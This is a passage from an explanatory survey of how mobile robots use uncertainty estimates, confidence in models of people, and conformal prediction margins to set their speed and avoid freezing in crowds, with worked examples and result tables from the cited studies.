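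The stopping rule gives the car a sensible default even when it has no data, but a designer must know what a safe default is. Richter and colleagues also chose by hand the four features, such as the distance to the nearest known obstacle, used to determine which examples count as similar. Kahn and colleagues' networks learned from camera images without hand-chosen features, but their robots' caution depended on how good the uncertainty estimate was.

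### How reliable the uncertainty estimates are

Research since 2025 has found problems with dropout in particular, and that ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) work better for some kinds of model than for others.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout on a simple task, learning a curve from 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle of the data. Two standard statistical methods correctly gave higher uncertainty inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly constant across the whole range. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the network made large errors in a region without data, but its uncertainty was no higher there.

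When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks that had started from different random weights, the uncertainty did grow where data was missing. This suggests that the separately trained networks in Kahn and colleagues' method may have contributed more useful information than dropout did. The real vehicles had only five such networks. But Djupskås and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects dropout entirely.

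Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, view ensembles more favourably. They consider agents that learn a model of how their actions change the world, then practise on sequences of events that the model generates. An agent can learn to exploit the model's errors and choose actions that work only in the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the spread between networks is a good indicator of these errors, provided the networks are large enough to represent the real system. Their method stops a generated sequence when it enters a region where the spread is too large, or when small errors have built up over many steps.

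With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world driving, and it substantially outperformed a conventional controller. A related method trains a safety filter that steers a robot away from failures and uncertain regions. The filter becomes less restrictive as the robot collects data and the well-understood region grows. Kahn and colleagues similarly aimed to let a robot move faster as it collected data.

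Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe how an agent can treat its model's uncertainty as randomness in the environment. Agents often predict a sequence by picking one network at random for each step. If the networks' predictions differ, switching between them adds jumps that the real system would not make, and these accumulate. In a simple test on a random walk, this made the predicted process much more random than the real one. An agent that trains on such sequences may learn to allow for dangers that do not exist. The researchers' method removes most of this false randomness from the forecast and keeps a separate measure of the model's uncertainty.

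Camera images also make uncertainty harder to measure. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied a popular type of model that compresses images into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. They trained it on four simulated movement tasks and measured its uncertainty by how much five additional networks disagreed. This measure was informative for a single step, but over 50 predicted steps the model's error grew and its uncertainty did not. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, the uncertainty started high and quickly fell to the level of a familiar state.

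The probable cause is that the imagined sequences drifted back towards situations that were common in the training data, regardless of what would really have happened. In a lobby, such a model might start with a hospital bed that was not in its training data and, a few steps later, predict an ordinary empty floor. Berger and colleagues also found that the model overestimated the rewards of its imagined sequences, which would tend to make an agent act too boldly. Kahn and colleagues' predictor avoids this problem because it gives one collision probability for a whole path, without predicting each step. The path lasts at most two seconds, so the predictor cannot predict later collisions.

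Uncertainty has also set the speed of a vehicle outdoors. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle whose planner allows for uncertainty in a learned forecast of the vehicle's own motion. On one drive, it covered about 3.3 kilometres in 8.7 minutes with no terrain-specific tuning of the planner. It slowed near trees and in tall grass, where its sensors could not confirm that the ground was clear. A limiter separate from the learned forecast capped its top speed.

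### When the obstacles move

Avoiding people is harder than avoiding a cylinder, because people move and react to the robot. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended Kahn and colleagues' method to a simulated agent that had to pass a moving pedestrian. They used networks that take in a series of past observations, since a person's recent movements help to predict the next one. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, gave 100 collision forecasts for each of 11 possible headings. The agent chose the heading with the lowest value of

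λ_v × variance of the forecasts + λ_c × mean forecast + λ_g × time to the goal

In this cost, uncertainty affects the agent's direction but has no direct effect on its speed. Lütjens and colleagues left out Kahn's speed term because slowing down or stopping is not always safe. On a motorway, for example, if a car brakes sharply because it is uncertain about the road ahead, the car behind may hit it. Their agent instead steers away from the uncertain region.

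The weights determine how wide a detour the agent will accept. After training, λ_v was 200, λ_c was 25 and λ_g was 2. If the forecasts for a heading have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance term adds 2 to the cost, as much as one more second of travel. A standard deviation of 30 points adds 18, not far below the 25 for a collision that is certain. The variance was measured on the probabilities, after the logistic function, unlike in the work of Kahn and colleagues. By their argument, this would understate the uncertainty when all the networks predict that a heading is safe.

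Lütjens and colleagues raised λ_v, the weight on uncertainty, steadily from −50,000 to 200, penalising uncertainty only later in training. While the weight is negative, the agent favours actions whose results it cannot yet predict. They tested this with a fixed obstacle close to the agent's starting point and directly in its way. With a constant penalty on uncertainty, the agent kept heading for the goal, and 80 per cent of runs ended in a collision. With the rising penalty, it explored other headings early on and learned a better policy. When the obstacle was further away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

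The rising penalty improves final performance but makes the agent less safe while it learns. Kahn and colleagues' robots were most cautious at the start, when they had the least data, whereas this agent took the most risks at that stage.

Once the agent was trained, Lütjens and colleagues tested whether its uncertainty rose in unfamiliar conditions. They interfered with its observations of the pedestrian in four ways and added up the variance over all 11 headings. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the total cannot exceed 2.75.

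| Observations of the pedestrian | Total variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Random noise added | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

The uncertainty rose in every case. The agent had fewer collisions than a version without the uncertainty term when observations were noisy or when the position or velocity was hidden. When observations were missing, the two versions had similar numbers of collisions, even though the uncertainty was higher than with noise or hidden velocities. High uncertainty therefore indicates that the input is unusual, but not how much caution will reduce collisions.

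In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues object that a learned collision probability can be uncertain and does not show how uncertain the policy is about which action to take. They instead measured the uncertainty in the policy's choice of speed and direction. Their simulated robot normally adapts to the behaviour of the people around it, but switches to conservative collision avoidance when its uncertainty is high. Switching reduced collisions when they disturbed the robot's environment.

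Flögel and colleagues also found dropout more sensitive to disturbances than an ensemble, which seems to conflict with the results of Djupskås and colleagues. But Flögel and colleagues switched off more units when measuring uncertainty than during training. They also tested responses to disturbances in navigation, while Djupskås and colleagues examined gaps in the data used to fit a curve. A designer would have to test an uncertainty estimate on the robot's own task, in the kinds of unfamiliar situations the robot is likely to meet.

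Lütjens and colleagues trained an agent among cooperative pedestrians, who did their share of the avoiding, and then tested it among pedestrians who did not make way. The agent's uncertainty did not rise significantly. The researchers suggested that the network may not have detected these pedestrians as unfamiliar, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while they are still some distance away. They also suspected that dropout gave overconfident estimates, and later results from Djupskås and colleagues make this more plausible.

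If the first explanation is right, adding more networks would not solve the problem. A visitor reading a phone and one about to step aside may look the same to the robot until they are close. The robot can tell them apart only by comparing what each person does with what it forecast, which is how methods based on model confidence work.

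## How confidence in a model of other people sets the robot's pace

A robot that cannot tell whether someone will step into its path can move anyway or wait and watch. Waiting takes time but gives the robot evidence about that person, so it can be the better choice even for a robot that is not risk-averse.

### When it pays to wait and see

Suppose the lobby robot meets a woman standing beside its route, and she will cross in front of it with probability p. If the robot goes at once and she crosses, they collide and the robot loses 100 points. If it waits two seconds, it loses 2 points but finds out what she is going to do. It then drives on if she stays put, or loses 3 more points by letting her pass. On average, going at once costs 100p points and waiting costs 2 + 3p. Going at once is therefore cheaper only if

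p < 2/97, or about 2 per cent

If a person has a 5 per cent chance of crossing, the robot loses 5 points on average by going and 2.15 by waiting. To minimise its average loss, it waits, even though the person will almost certainly stand still. Waiting helps because the robot can use what it sees during the pause to choose its next action.

With a penalty of 1,000, the limit falls to 2/997, or about 0.2 per cent. The robot now goes only if it estimates at least a 99.8 per cent chance that she will stay put, up from 98 per cent.

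Two seconds of watching will often leave some doubt about whether a person will cross. Suppose that during a two-second look, 90 per cent of people about to cross shift their weight, and so do 10 per cent of those who are not. If the chance of crossing starts at 10 per cent, seeing no shift in one look lowers it to 1.2 per cent, and seeing none in a second look lowers it to 0.14 per cent. With a collision penalty of 100, a robot that goes after the first look loses 1.2 points on average. That is less than it would lose by looking again, so it goes. If the penalty is 1,000, the average loss rises to 12 points, and the robot does better to let the person pass or keep watching. Further watching gains the robot nothing if the person's behaviour gives no clue to what they will do.

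Researchers treat such choices as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here the woman's intention. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible intention, and updates it after every observation. Waiting can score well because the agent values an action partly by the choices that later observations will make possible. In 2015, Bai and colleagues applied this kind of planning to autonomous driving in a crowd. A practical planner has to approximate because the calculation grows quickly with the number of people. For example, 20 pedestrians with five possible destinations each have about 95 trillion combinations of intentions. A reinforcement-learning policy with a memory can also learn to pause and watch if pausing leads to a higher return in training.

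All this depends on a realistic value of p. The robot has to get that value from its model of others, which forecasts how nearby people will move.

### Measuring how far to trust the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a running estimate of how well its model explained a person's movements. The robot, a small quadcopter, had to cross a room where someone was walking. Its top speed in each direction was 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's walking speed, so it could not count on dodging them at the last moment.

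The model assumes that the person is walking to a known place by the shortest route. It gives each possible step a value, Q, which is lower the longer the route that begins with that step. She is *noisily rational*, meaning that she usually takes the best step but sometimes takes a worse one. The probability of a step is proportional to

e^(β·Q)

When β is 0, every step is equally likely. As β grows, the best step becomes almost certain. Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. A woman's detour round a spilled coffee is sensible, and looks irrational only because the robot's model does not include the spill.

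To see how the estimate changes, suppose a person can take one of three steps, with values of 0, −1 and −2, and β is either 10 or 0.05.

| Step | Value | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 0 | 99.995% | 35.0% |
| Slightly off course | −1 | 0.0045% | 33.3% |
| Well off course | −2 | 0.0000002% | 31.7% |

The robot starts by giving the two values of β equal probability. After each step, it multiplies the probability of each β by the probability of the observed step under that β, then rescales the two results so they add up to 1. A straight step is about 2.9 times as likely under the high value as under the low one. One straight step raises the probability of high confidence from 50 to 74 per cent, a second raises it to 89 per cent and a third to 96 per cent.

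If she then steps slightly off course, the probability of high confidence drops to 0.3 per cent, because that step is about 7,300 times as likely under the low value. She must take six more straight steps before the probability rises back above 50 per cent, and nine before it returns to 96. The robot therefore becomes cautious after one unexpected step and stays cautious until it has made a run of correct forecasts.

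The real system used about ten values of β. Between observations, it also shifted the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities, so older steps counted for less. It could consider several known destinations at once, and its confidence then fell only when none of them explained the person's route.

### From confidence to a flight path

The robot uses its belief about β to forecast the person's position several steps ahead. When confidence is high, the forecast is a narrow band leading to her destination, and the robot can fly close beside it. Low confidence spreads the forecast over much of the floor, so the robot has to make a wider detour.

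The planner rejects any point on a path where the person has more than a 1 per cent chance of being close enough for a collision. "Close enough" means within a square of 30 centimetres around her, enlarged by the maximum distance the quadcopter could stray from its planned path.

The 1 per cent limit applies to the most dangerous single moment, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. If a path had five moments with a risk of 0.8 per cent each, and the risks were independent, the total would be nearly 4 per cent, and the planner would still accept it. In reality the risks are related, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

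### The test with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations, then replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared a robot that adapted its confidence with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

| What the robot's model left out | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
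| A coffee spill in her way | Adaptive robot usually stayed further away | Adaptive robot was fastest |
| One of her destinations | Similar for all three robots | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

When the model was complete, adapting the robot's confidence in it made no difference. Fisac and colleagues had expected the robot with permanently low confidence to be slower in that case, but it wasn't. Adapting helped only when people did something the model could not explain.

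In the coffee-spill test, even the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because a very wide forecast puts little probability in any one place. The room was 3.66 metres square, so a forecast spread evenly over the floor gives each 30-centimetre square a probability of about 0.7 per cent. That is below the limit, before any allowance for straying off the path. A robot with a vaguer forecast may therefore accept a path that it would reject with a sharper one. Fisac and colleagues did not test this explanation.

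Both of the other robots had extreme settings, so the experiment cannot rule out that a fixed β of, say, 1 would have done nearly as well as the adaptive version.

The method assumes that people ignore the robot, so the robot has to avoid every collision itself. The simulation used recordings of people walking, who could not react to the quadcopter, so it could not show how much the assumption hurts the robot's performance around people who would have made way. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around one person as a demonstration. Neither test involved several people at once.

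The same idea can work with a forecast from a neural network. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) use a network that forecasts how a driver will steer and accelerate, and gives a variance for each forecast. They divide this variance by a confidence value that is at most 1. A confidence of 0.25, for example, doubles the standard deviation, so the self-driving car allows for a wider range of positions the other driver could reach. That range takes too long to calculate on the road, so they calculate it in advance for all confidence values.

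In one illustrated example, another driver makes an unexpected U-turn at a junction. A car that tracks its confidence in its model of other drivers detects the danger two seconds earlier than a car that does not, which is 20 metres of road at 10 metres per second. The first car stops before the line, while the second crashes.

### Margins sized by recent mistakes

Unlike model confidence, which requires a forecast that gives probabilities, *conformal prediction* works with any forecast, because it uses only a record of past errors. The robot predicts where a person will be in, say, half a second, and later measures how far off the prediction was. It then draws a circle around its next prediction, just large enough to have contained most of the earlier errors.

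Suppose the robot has 19 past prediction errors and needs a circle that will contain the person 90 per cent of the time. It sorts the errors by size and uses the 18th smallest as the radius. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90 per cent, chance of being no larger than the radius. This holds for any distribution of errors and any predictor, though a poor predictor produces larger circles.

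It does assume that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption fails if a fire alarm makes visitors hurry, because later errors will then tend to be larger than earlier ones.

*Adaptive conformal inference* deals with such changes by correcting the margin after every forecast. For a target of 90 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.1, the margin grows by 9 centimetres each time a person is outside the circle and shrinks by 1 centimetre each time the person is inside. One miss cancels nine hits, so the margin settles where about one forecast in ten misses. If the errors suddenly grow by 45 centimetres, the margin catches up after five misses, but it takes 45 hits to shrink back once the crowd has calmed down.

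The margin affects the robot's pace because it takes up floor space. Suppose a robot 40 centimetres wide is heading for a 2-metre gap between two people. With a margin of 30 centimetres around each person, it needs 1 metre and can go through. With margins of 90 centimetres, it needs 2.2 metres and has to wait or go round.

The ensembles that Lütjens and colleagues used can sometimes detect an unfamiliar situation before anything goes wrong, whereas a conformal margin widens only after the forecasts have been inaccurate.

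### A policy trained with margins

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used adaptive margins to train a crowd-navigation policy by reinforcement learning. Their simulated robot had to cross a 12-metre square where 20 people were walking. At each step, the policy received five forecast positions for each person and the current margin for each forecast. It earned points for getting closer to the goal and 10 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for a collision.

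With these rewards, a robot is better off moving even if it crashes on almost a third of its attempts, so the collision penalty does little to make it cautious. The extra caution comes from a second score, which rises whenever the robot comes within 25 centimetres of a person or enters the margins around that person's next two forecast positions. Training keeps the average of this second score per episode close to a limit the designer sets.

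Yao and colleagues trained each version three times and tested it on 1,250 crossings.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Travel time | Collisions when some people rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 92.7% | 7.3% | 12.9 s | 25.8% |
| Policy receives margins | 94.1% | 5.9% | 13.4 s | 23.0% |
| Policy receives margins, with a limit on entering them | 96.9% | 2.9% | 17.5 s | 12.8% |

Giving the policy the margins made only a small difference. Most of the improvement, and nearly all of the extra travel time, came with the limit on entering them. In the last column, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The policy had not trained with people that fast, and even the best version collided on about one crossing in eight. When people moved in tight groups, that version succeeded on 94.1 per cent of crossings and took 20.2 seconds.

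The limited version was cautious mainly in its choice of route, often going round a crowd instead of through it. It took 31 per cent longer than the version that only received the margins, but it also travelled 22 per cent further. In a later test by other researchers, it still averaged about 0.98 metres per second, close to the robot's maximum of 1.

The designer can trade speed for safety by changing the limit. Yao and colleagues tested five limits, each with one trained policy:

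| Limit on cost per episode | Success | Collisions | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97.0% | 2.8% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 94.6% | 5.4% | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 13.0 s |

Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saved 2.4 seconds per crossing and added only three collisions in 1,250 crossings, which could be due to chance. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 saved another 2.6 seconds but added 30 collisions. Some of the robot's caution at the strictest setting may therefore have added almost no safety. Yao and colleagues still recommend the lowest limit at which training works, because they put safety first.

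They trained these policies among simulated people who ignored the robot. To test whether this mattered, they trained others among people who made way for it, then swapped the crowds. A policy trained with people who made way collided on 0.9 per cent of crossings in that crowd, but on 49.5 per cent when people ignored it. A policy trained with people who ignored it collided on 2.9 per cent of crossings in its own crowd and on 0.1 per cent when people made way. The more pessimistic training was therefore safer in both crowds. They do not report travel times for the swapped crowds, so its effect on travel time there is unknown.

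Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real wheeled robot without retraining it. In one encounter, the robot slowed as a person approached across its path, turned to pass behind them and was clear about a second and a half later. In another, a person walked in circles around the robot and then stood still. The margin grew during the circling because the predictor could not predict that motion, then took about three seconds to shrink to almost nothing once the person stopped.

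### Margins with a better shape

A circular margin wastes space if most errors lie in one direction. For example, a predictor may estimate someone's direction well but her speed badly, so its errors reach 1 metre along her path and only 25 centimetres to the side. A circle large enough to contain them covers 3.1 square metres, while an ellipse covers 0.8.

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) estimated the shape of such an ellipse from past errors in the forecasts for each person and adjusted its size as before. They also changed the training to give more weight to the policy's worst episodes. They compared the resulting policy with the 2025 policy from Yao and colleagues in the familiar crowd and in three new ones.

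| Crowd | Policy | Success | Collisions | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2025 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 17.5 s |
| Familiar | 2026 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 17.0 s |
| Fast stream crossing the route | 2025 | 70.6% | 26.8% | 18.8 s |
| Fast stream crossing the route | 2026 | 77.7% | 21.4% | 17.4 s |
| Two streams merging | 2025 | 77.4% | 19.9% | 31.7 s |
| Two streams merging | 2026 | 84.8% | 13.3% | 27.2 s |
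| People who speed up | 2025 | 69.8% | 30.1% | 17.8 s |
| People who speed up | 2026 | 75.4% | 24.3% | 17.0 s |

The newer policy had fewer collisions in every crowd and also took less time, so some of the older policy's detours had not improved safety. But the newer policy spent more time in places that people were about to occupy (4.3 per cent of steps in the familiar crowd, against 3.1 per cent for the older policy). Hospital visitors might find that unpleasant even if the robot never touched them.

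Li and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by training a version with the new method but circular margins. Replacing the circles with ellipses cut collisions by 4.2 percentage points in the crossing stream, 1.9 in the merging streams and 0.8 among people who sped up. The new training therefore accounted for most of the 5.8-point improvement over the 2025 policy in the last case, where a better shape helps little because people's speed has changed more than their direction.

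All the new crowds were still dangerous. In the crossing stream, where people walked at about 1.8 metres per second, the newer policy collided on more than a fifth of its crossings. No hospital could accept that collision rate, even though the policy was nearly as good as any other policy in the familiar crowd.

### What the guarantees assume

A 90 per cent guarantee in conformal prediction applies to the forecasts. It does not guarantee that 90 per cent of crossings will be collision-free, or that the robot will stay outside the margins. In the two reinforcement-learning methods, the robot loses points for entering a margin during training, but nothing prevents it from entering one afterwards.

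The margins drawn around forecast positions can contain people's true positions less often than intended. In a familiar crowd, the margins that Yao and colleagues used contained the true position 90 to 92 per cent of the time. In the crossing stream, Li and colleagues found that circular margins contained it 77 per cent of the time one step ahead and 73 per cent two steps ahead. At one moment in that stream, the circles contained only 52 per cent of the people. Ellipses raised the one-step and two-step figures to 81 and 79 per cent and, averaged over the crossing and merging streams, took up 60 per cent less space than circles. Li and colleagues capped the size of the margins so that the robot could still move, and they note that the nominal guarantee no longer holds once a margin reaches the cap.

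Some planners that do not use reinforcement learning must keep to the margins, but their guarantees hold only under certain conditions. People's movements depend partly on what the robot does, so the program in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes a plan, simulates how people would respond, measures the forecast errors in the simulation and plans again with new margins based on those errors. The guarantee requires that this process settles on a stable plan, that some plan satisfies all the margins, and that real people respond as the simulated ones do. In the experiments, the same program simulated people for the planner and controlled the people in the test.

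The guarantee also weakens as the crowd grows. If each forecast may fail with probability α, the chance that the robot avoids N people over T steps is at least 1 − α·N·T. Huang and colleagues tested 10 people over 5 steps with α at 5 per cent, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of avoiding everyone, α would have to be 0.02 per cent. The robot would then need at least 4,999 past forecast errors, and with exactly that many, the margin would have to equal the largest.

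Their planner did far better than this bound. It reached the goal without a collision in 96 to 99 of 100 tests with 10 people, depending on its settings. An older method with fixed margins did so in 99 or 100, so the results do not show that the more elaborate method is safer.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, offer a guarantee about the long-run average instead. Their planner first looks for an efficient path, with penalties for entering the margins, then checks whether the path stays clear of them. If it does not, the robot tries alternatives such as slowing, turning or holding still, and brakes if none passes the check. The theorem limits the share of time steps on which the robot comes too close to someone. That share is at most the designer's target, plus the share of steps on which the robot missed a person or found no action that passed, plus an allowance that shrinks over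 time.

The allowance shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. With one of the method's tuning constants set to 1, the allowance is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps. A single crossing of a lobby lasts only a few hundred steps, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about it.

The experiments show how much badly sized margins can slow a robot. Guo and colleagues compared their planner with an older one that also used adaptive conformal margins but built them directly into its plans. With eight people walking towards the robot, the new planner succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, had no collisions and took 39 seconds on average. The older planner had few collisions but took 102 seconds, and it never reached the goal within the time limit. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, but the difference in time is too large to be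 due to chance.

Guo and colleagues found the cause in a separate test. When the pattern of movement changed, the older method's margins repeatedly grew to infinity. No path can satisfy an infinite margin, so the planner could find no acceptable path even when there was room to pass.

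## Why a robot can stop altogether among people

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this stalling the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a safe path usually exists. A large collision penalty can also teach a robot to stay still, but a frozen robot would move if its forecasts left a safe path open.

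### How forecasts close every gap

Suppose the 40-centimetre-wide robot again has to pass between two people standing 2 metres apart. The robot is less sure where they will be the further ahead it looks. It allows a margin of 20 centimetres around each person now, plus 25 centimetres for every second of forecast. After t seconds, the clear space between the two margins is

2 − 2 × (0.2 + 0.25·t) = 1.6 − 0.5·t metres

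| Seconds ahead | Margin around each person | Clear space | Room for the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 1.6 m | Yes |
| 1 | 0.45 m | 1.1 m | Yes |
| 2 | 0.70 m | 0.6 m | Yes |
| 3 | 0.95 m | 0.1 m | No |
| 4 | 1.20 m | None, the margins overlap | No |

The robot calculates that it will fit through the gap only if it can get there within 2.4 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it will go through the gap if it starts 2 metres away but not if it starts 4 metres away, even though neither person has moved.

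With only two people, the robot can drive closer and look again. Its new forecast covers less time, so the predicted gap between them reopens. In a crowd, there are more people behind the first two, and the gaps between them are further ahead. A planner that requires a clear path all the way to the door never sets off, while one that plans only two seconds ahead may drive into the crowd and get stuck.

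Trautman, Ma and colleagues called this growth an "uncertainty explosion" in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013). Other researchers had tried to control it by modelling how individuals move more accurately, or by holding the forecast's uncertainty at a low value. In the example, a better forecast that makes the margin grow half as fast keeps the gap open for 4.8 seconds instead of 2.4.

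### Why perfect forecasts are not enough

Trautman and Krause made the stronger claim that neither the forecasts of individuals nor their uncertainty has much to do with freezing. Suppose a row of people is walking towards the robot with gaps of 50 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 60. Even if the robot knows each person's route exactly, no gap is wide enough, so it has to back away or go round the whole row. But people usually shift a little to let someone through. If the two nearest people each moved 10 centimetres aside, the gap between them would be 70 centimetres.

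People make room for a robot only if it comes forward, and a separate forecast for each person leaves this out. Even a "perfect" forecast of this kind is accurate only for people who ignore the robot. A complete forecast would include where each person will go both if the robot advances and if it waits.

The claim fits dense crowds, where the gaps are too narrow even without a margin for error, but it is less convincing for sparse ones. In the two-person example, only uncertainty closes the gap, and the older planner that Guo and colleagues tested got stuck because its margins grew to infinity.

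### Forecasting the robot and the people together

Trautman and colleagues' solution was to forecast everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. Their model starts with a separate *Gaussian process* for the robot and each person, which assigns probabilities to whole smooth paths. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α·e^(−d/(2h²))

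where d is the distance between the two, h sets the width of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α = 0.99, h = 0.5 and distances in metres, the factor is 0.98 for a pair 2 metres apart but 0.34 for a pair 20 centimetres apart. Combinations in which people nearly collide therefore become improbable. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd and repeats the calculation.

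In a joint forecast, the robot and the person both shift sideways to avoid a collision. Suppose a robot and a woman are heading straight for each other and need to pass 60 centimetres apart. If their sideways shifts follow the same bell curve, with small shifts more likely than large ones, the most probable solution is for each to shift 30 centimetres. If her curve is half as wide as the robot's, the most probable solution is for the robot to shift 48 centimetres and the woman 12. With a separate forecast, the robot has to shift all 60 centimetres itself, which may take it into the next person's path.

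### The cafeteria trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through whoever happened to be there. They completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. They counted each emergency stop as an unsafe run.

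| How the planner forecast people | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Jointly, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Jointly, with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

A larger share of the joint planners' runs took place in sparse crowds, so the raw percentages exaggerate their advantage. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of densities that the separate-forecast planner faced. After this correction, the better joint planner was about twice as safe as the separate-forecast planner, instead of more than three times as safe. The difference is still large, though some of the groups used to calculate it contain only two or three runs.

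The separate-forecast planner often crept along the walls to avoid people, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A simpler planner drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was never unsafe, but it stopped entirely when the density rose above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, the joint planners also failed consistently.

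People had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. The first version, a low base carrying a laptop and a camera, was almost invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so Trautman and colleagues gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The robot also kept turning on the spot to look for a path when its way was blocked. Trautman and colleagues argue that people find a motionless robot hard to understand, since it might be waiting or switched off. If so, a frozen robot may get less help from the crowd than one that keeps moving.

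### When people do not make way

A robot that counts on others to yield risks a collision when they don't. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes it predicts people's behaviour correctly, and that this assumption is presumably untrue. In the earlier example, the robot shifts 30 centimetres and expects the woman to do the same. If she is reading her phone and walks straight on, the robot has only half the clearance it needs.

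The danger of relying on people's cooperation depends on how late the robot can still correct a mistake. The cafeteria robot needed half a second to stop and would travel about 8 centimetres while braking from 0.3 metres per second. A car braking from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres. The cafeteria results therefore do not show that a faster vehicle can safely rely on cooperation.

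Learned policies can also depend too heavily on cooperation. Yao and colleagues trained a crowd policy among people who made way for it. When people ignored it, it collided on about half its crossings. A safer robot would move forward as if people might yield, but only while it could still stop if they didn't. It could also use model confidence to check whether each person was making room.

### Training a policy to keep moving

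A reinforcement-learning policy can learn to move through a crowd without explicitly forecasting each person's movement. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a policy that turns a laser scan, the robot's velocity and the position of its next goal into a movement command. They tested it in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport. They counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds, and as lost if the error in its estimated position stayed above 3 metres for 10 seconds.

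| Method | Frozen: corridor, supermarket, airport | Lost | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 65%, 82%, 84% | 32%, 18%, 16% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
| Learned policy | 17%, 10%, 5% | 63%, 86%, 71% | 20%, 4%, 24% |
| Learned policy with recovery | 3%, 12%, 28% | 36%, 20%, 10% | 61%, 68%, 62% |

With the learned policy, the robot froze much less often but usually got lost, because the crowd hid the walls and corners it used to work out its position. Fan and colleagues therefore added a recovery mode, which sends a lost robot to a place with many distinctive corners. To judge which places it can reach through the crowd, the robot uses the network that estimated expected returns during training.

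Some of the freezing had little to do with collisions and happened because the conventional robot had lost its position. It turned on the spot to look for landmarks, and a robot that does this for ten seconds counts as frozen.

Fan and colleagues report no collision rate, and their percentages for frozen, lost and successful runs add up to 100 in every case. Their results therefore do not show whether the learned policy kept moving by finding better paths or by taking greater risks.

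In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested the earlier learned policy that Fan and colleagues had built on. In one test, a single person walked straight at the robot at 1 metre per second and stopped in front of it. The robot froze every time, whether the person started 3 or 4 metres away.

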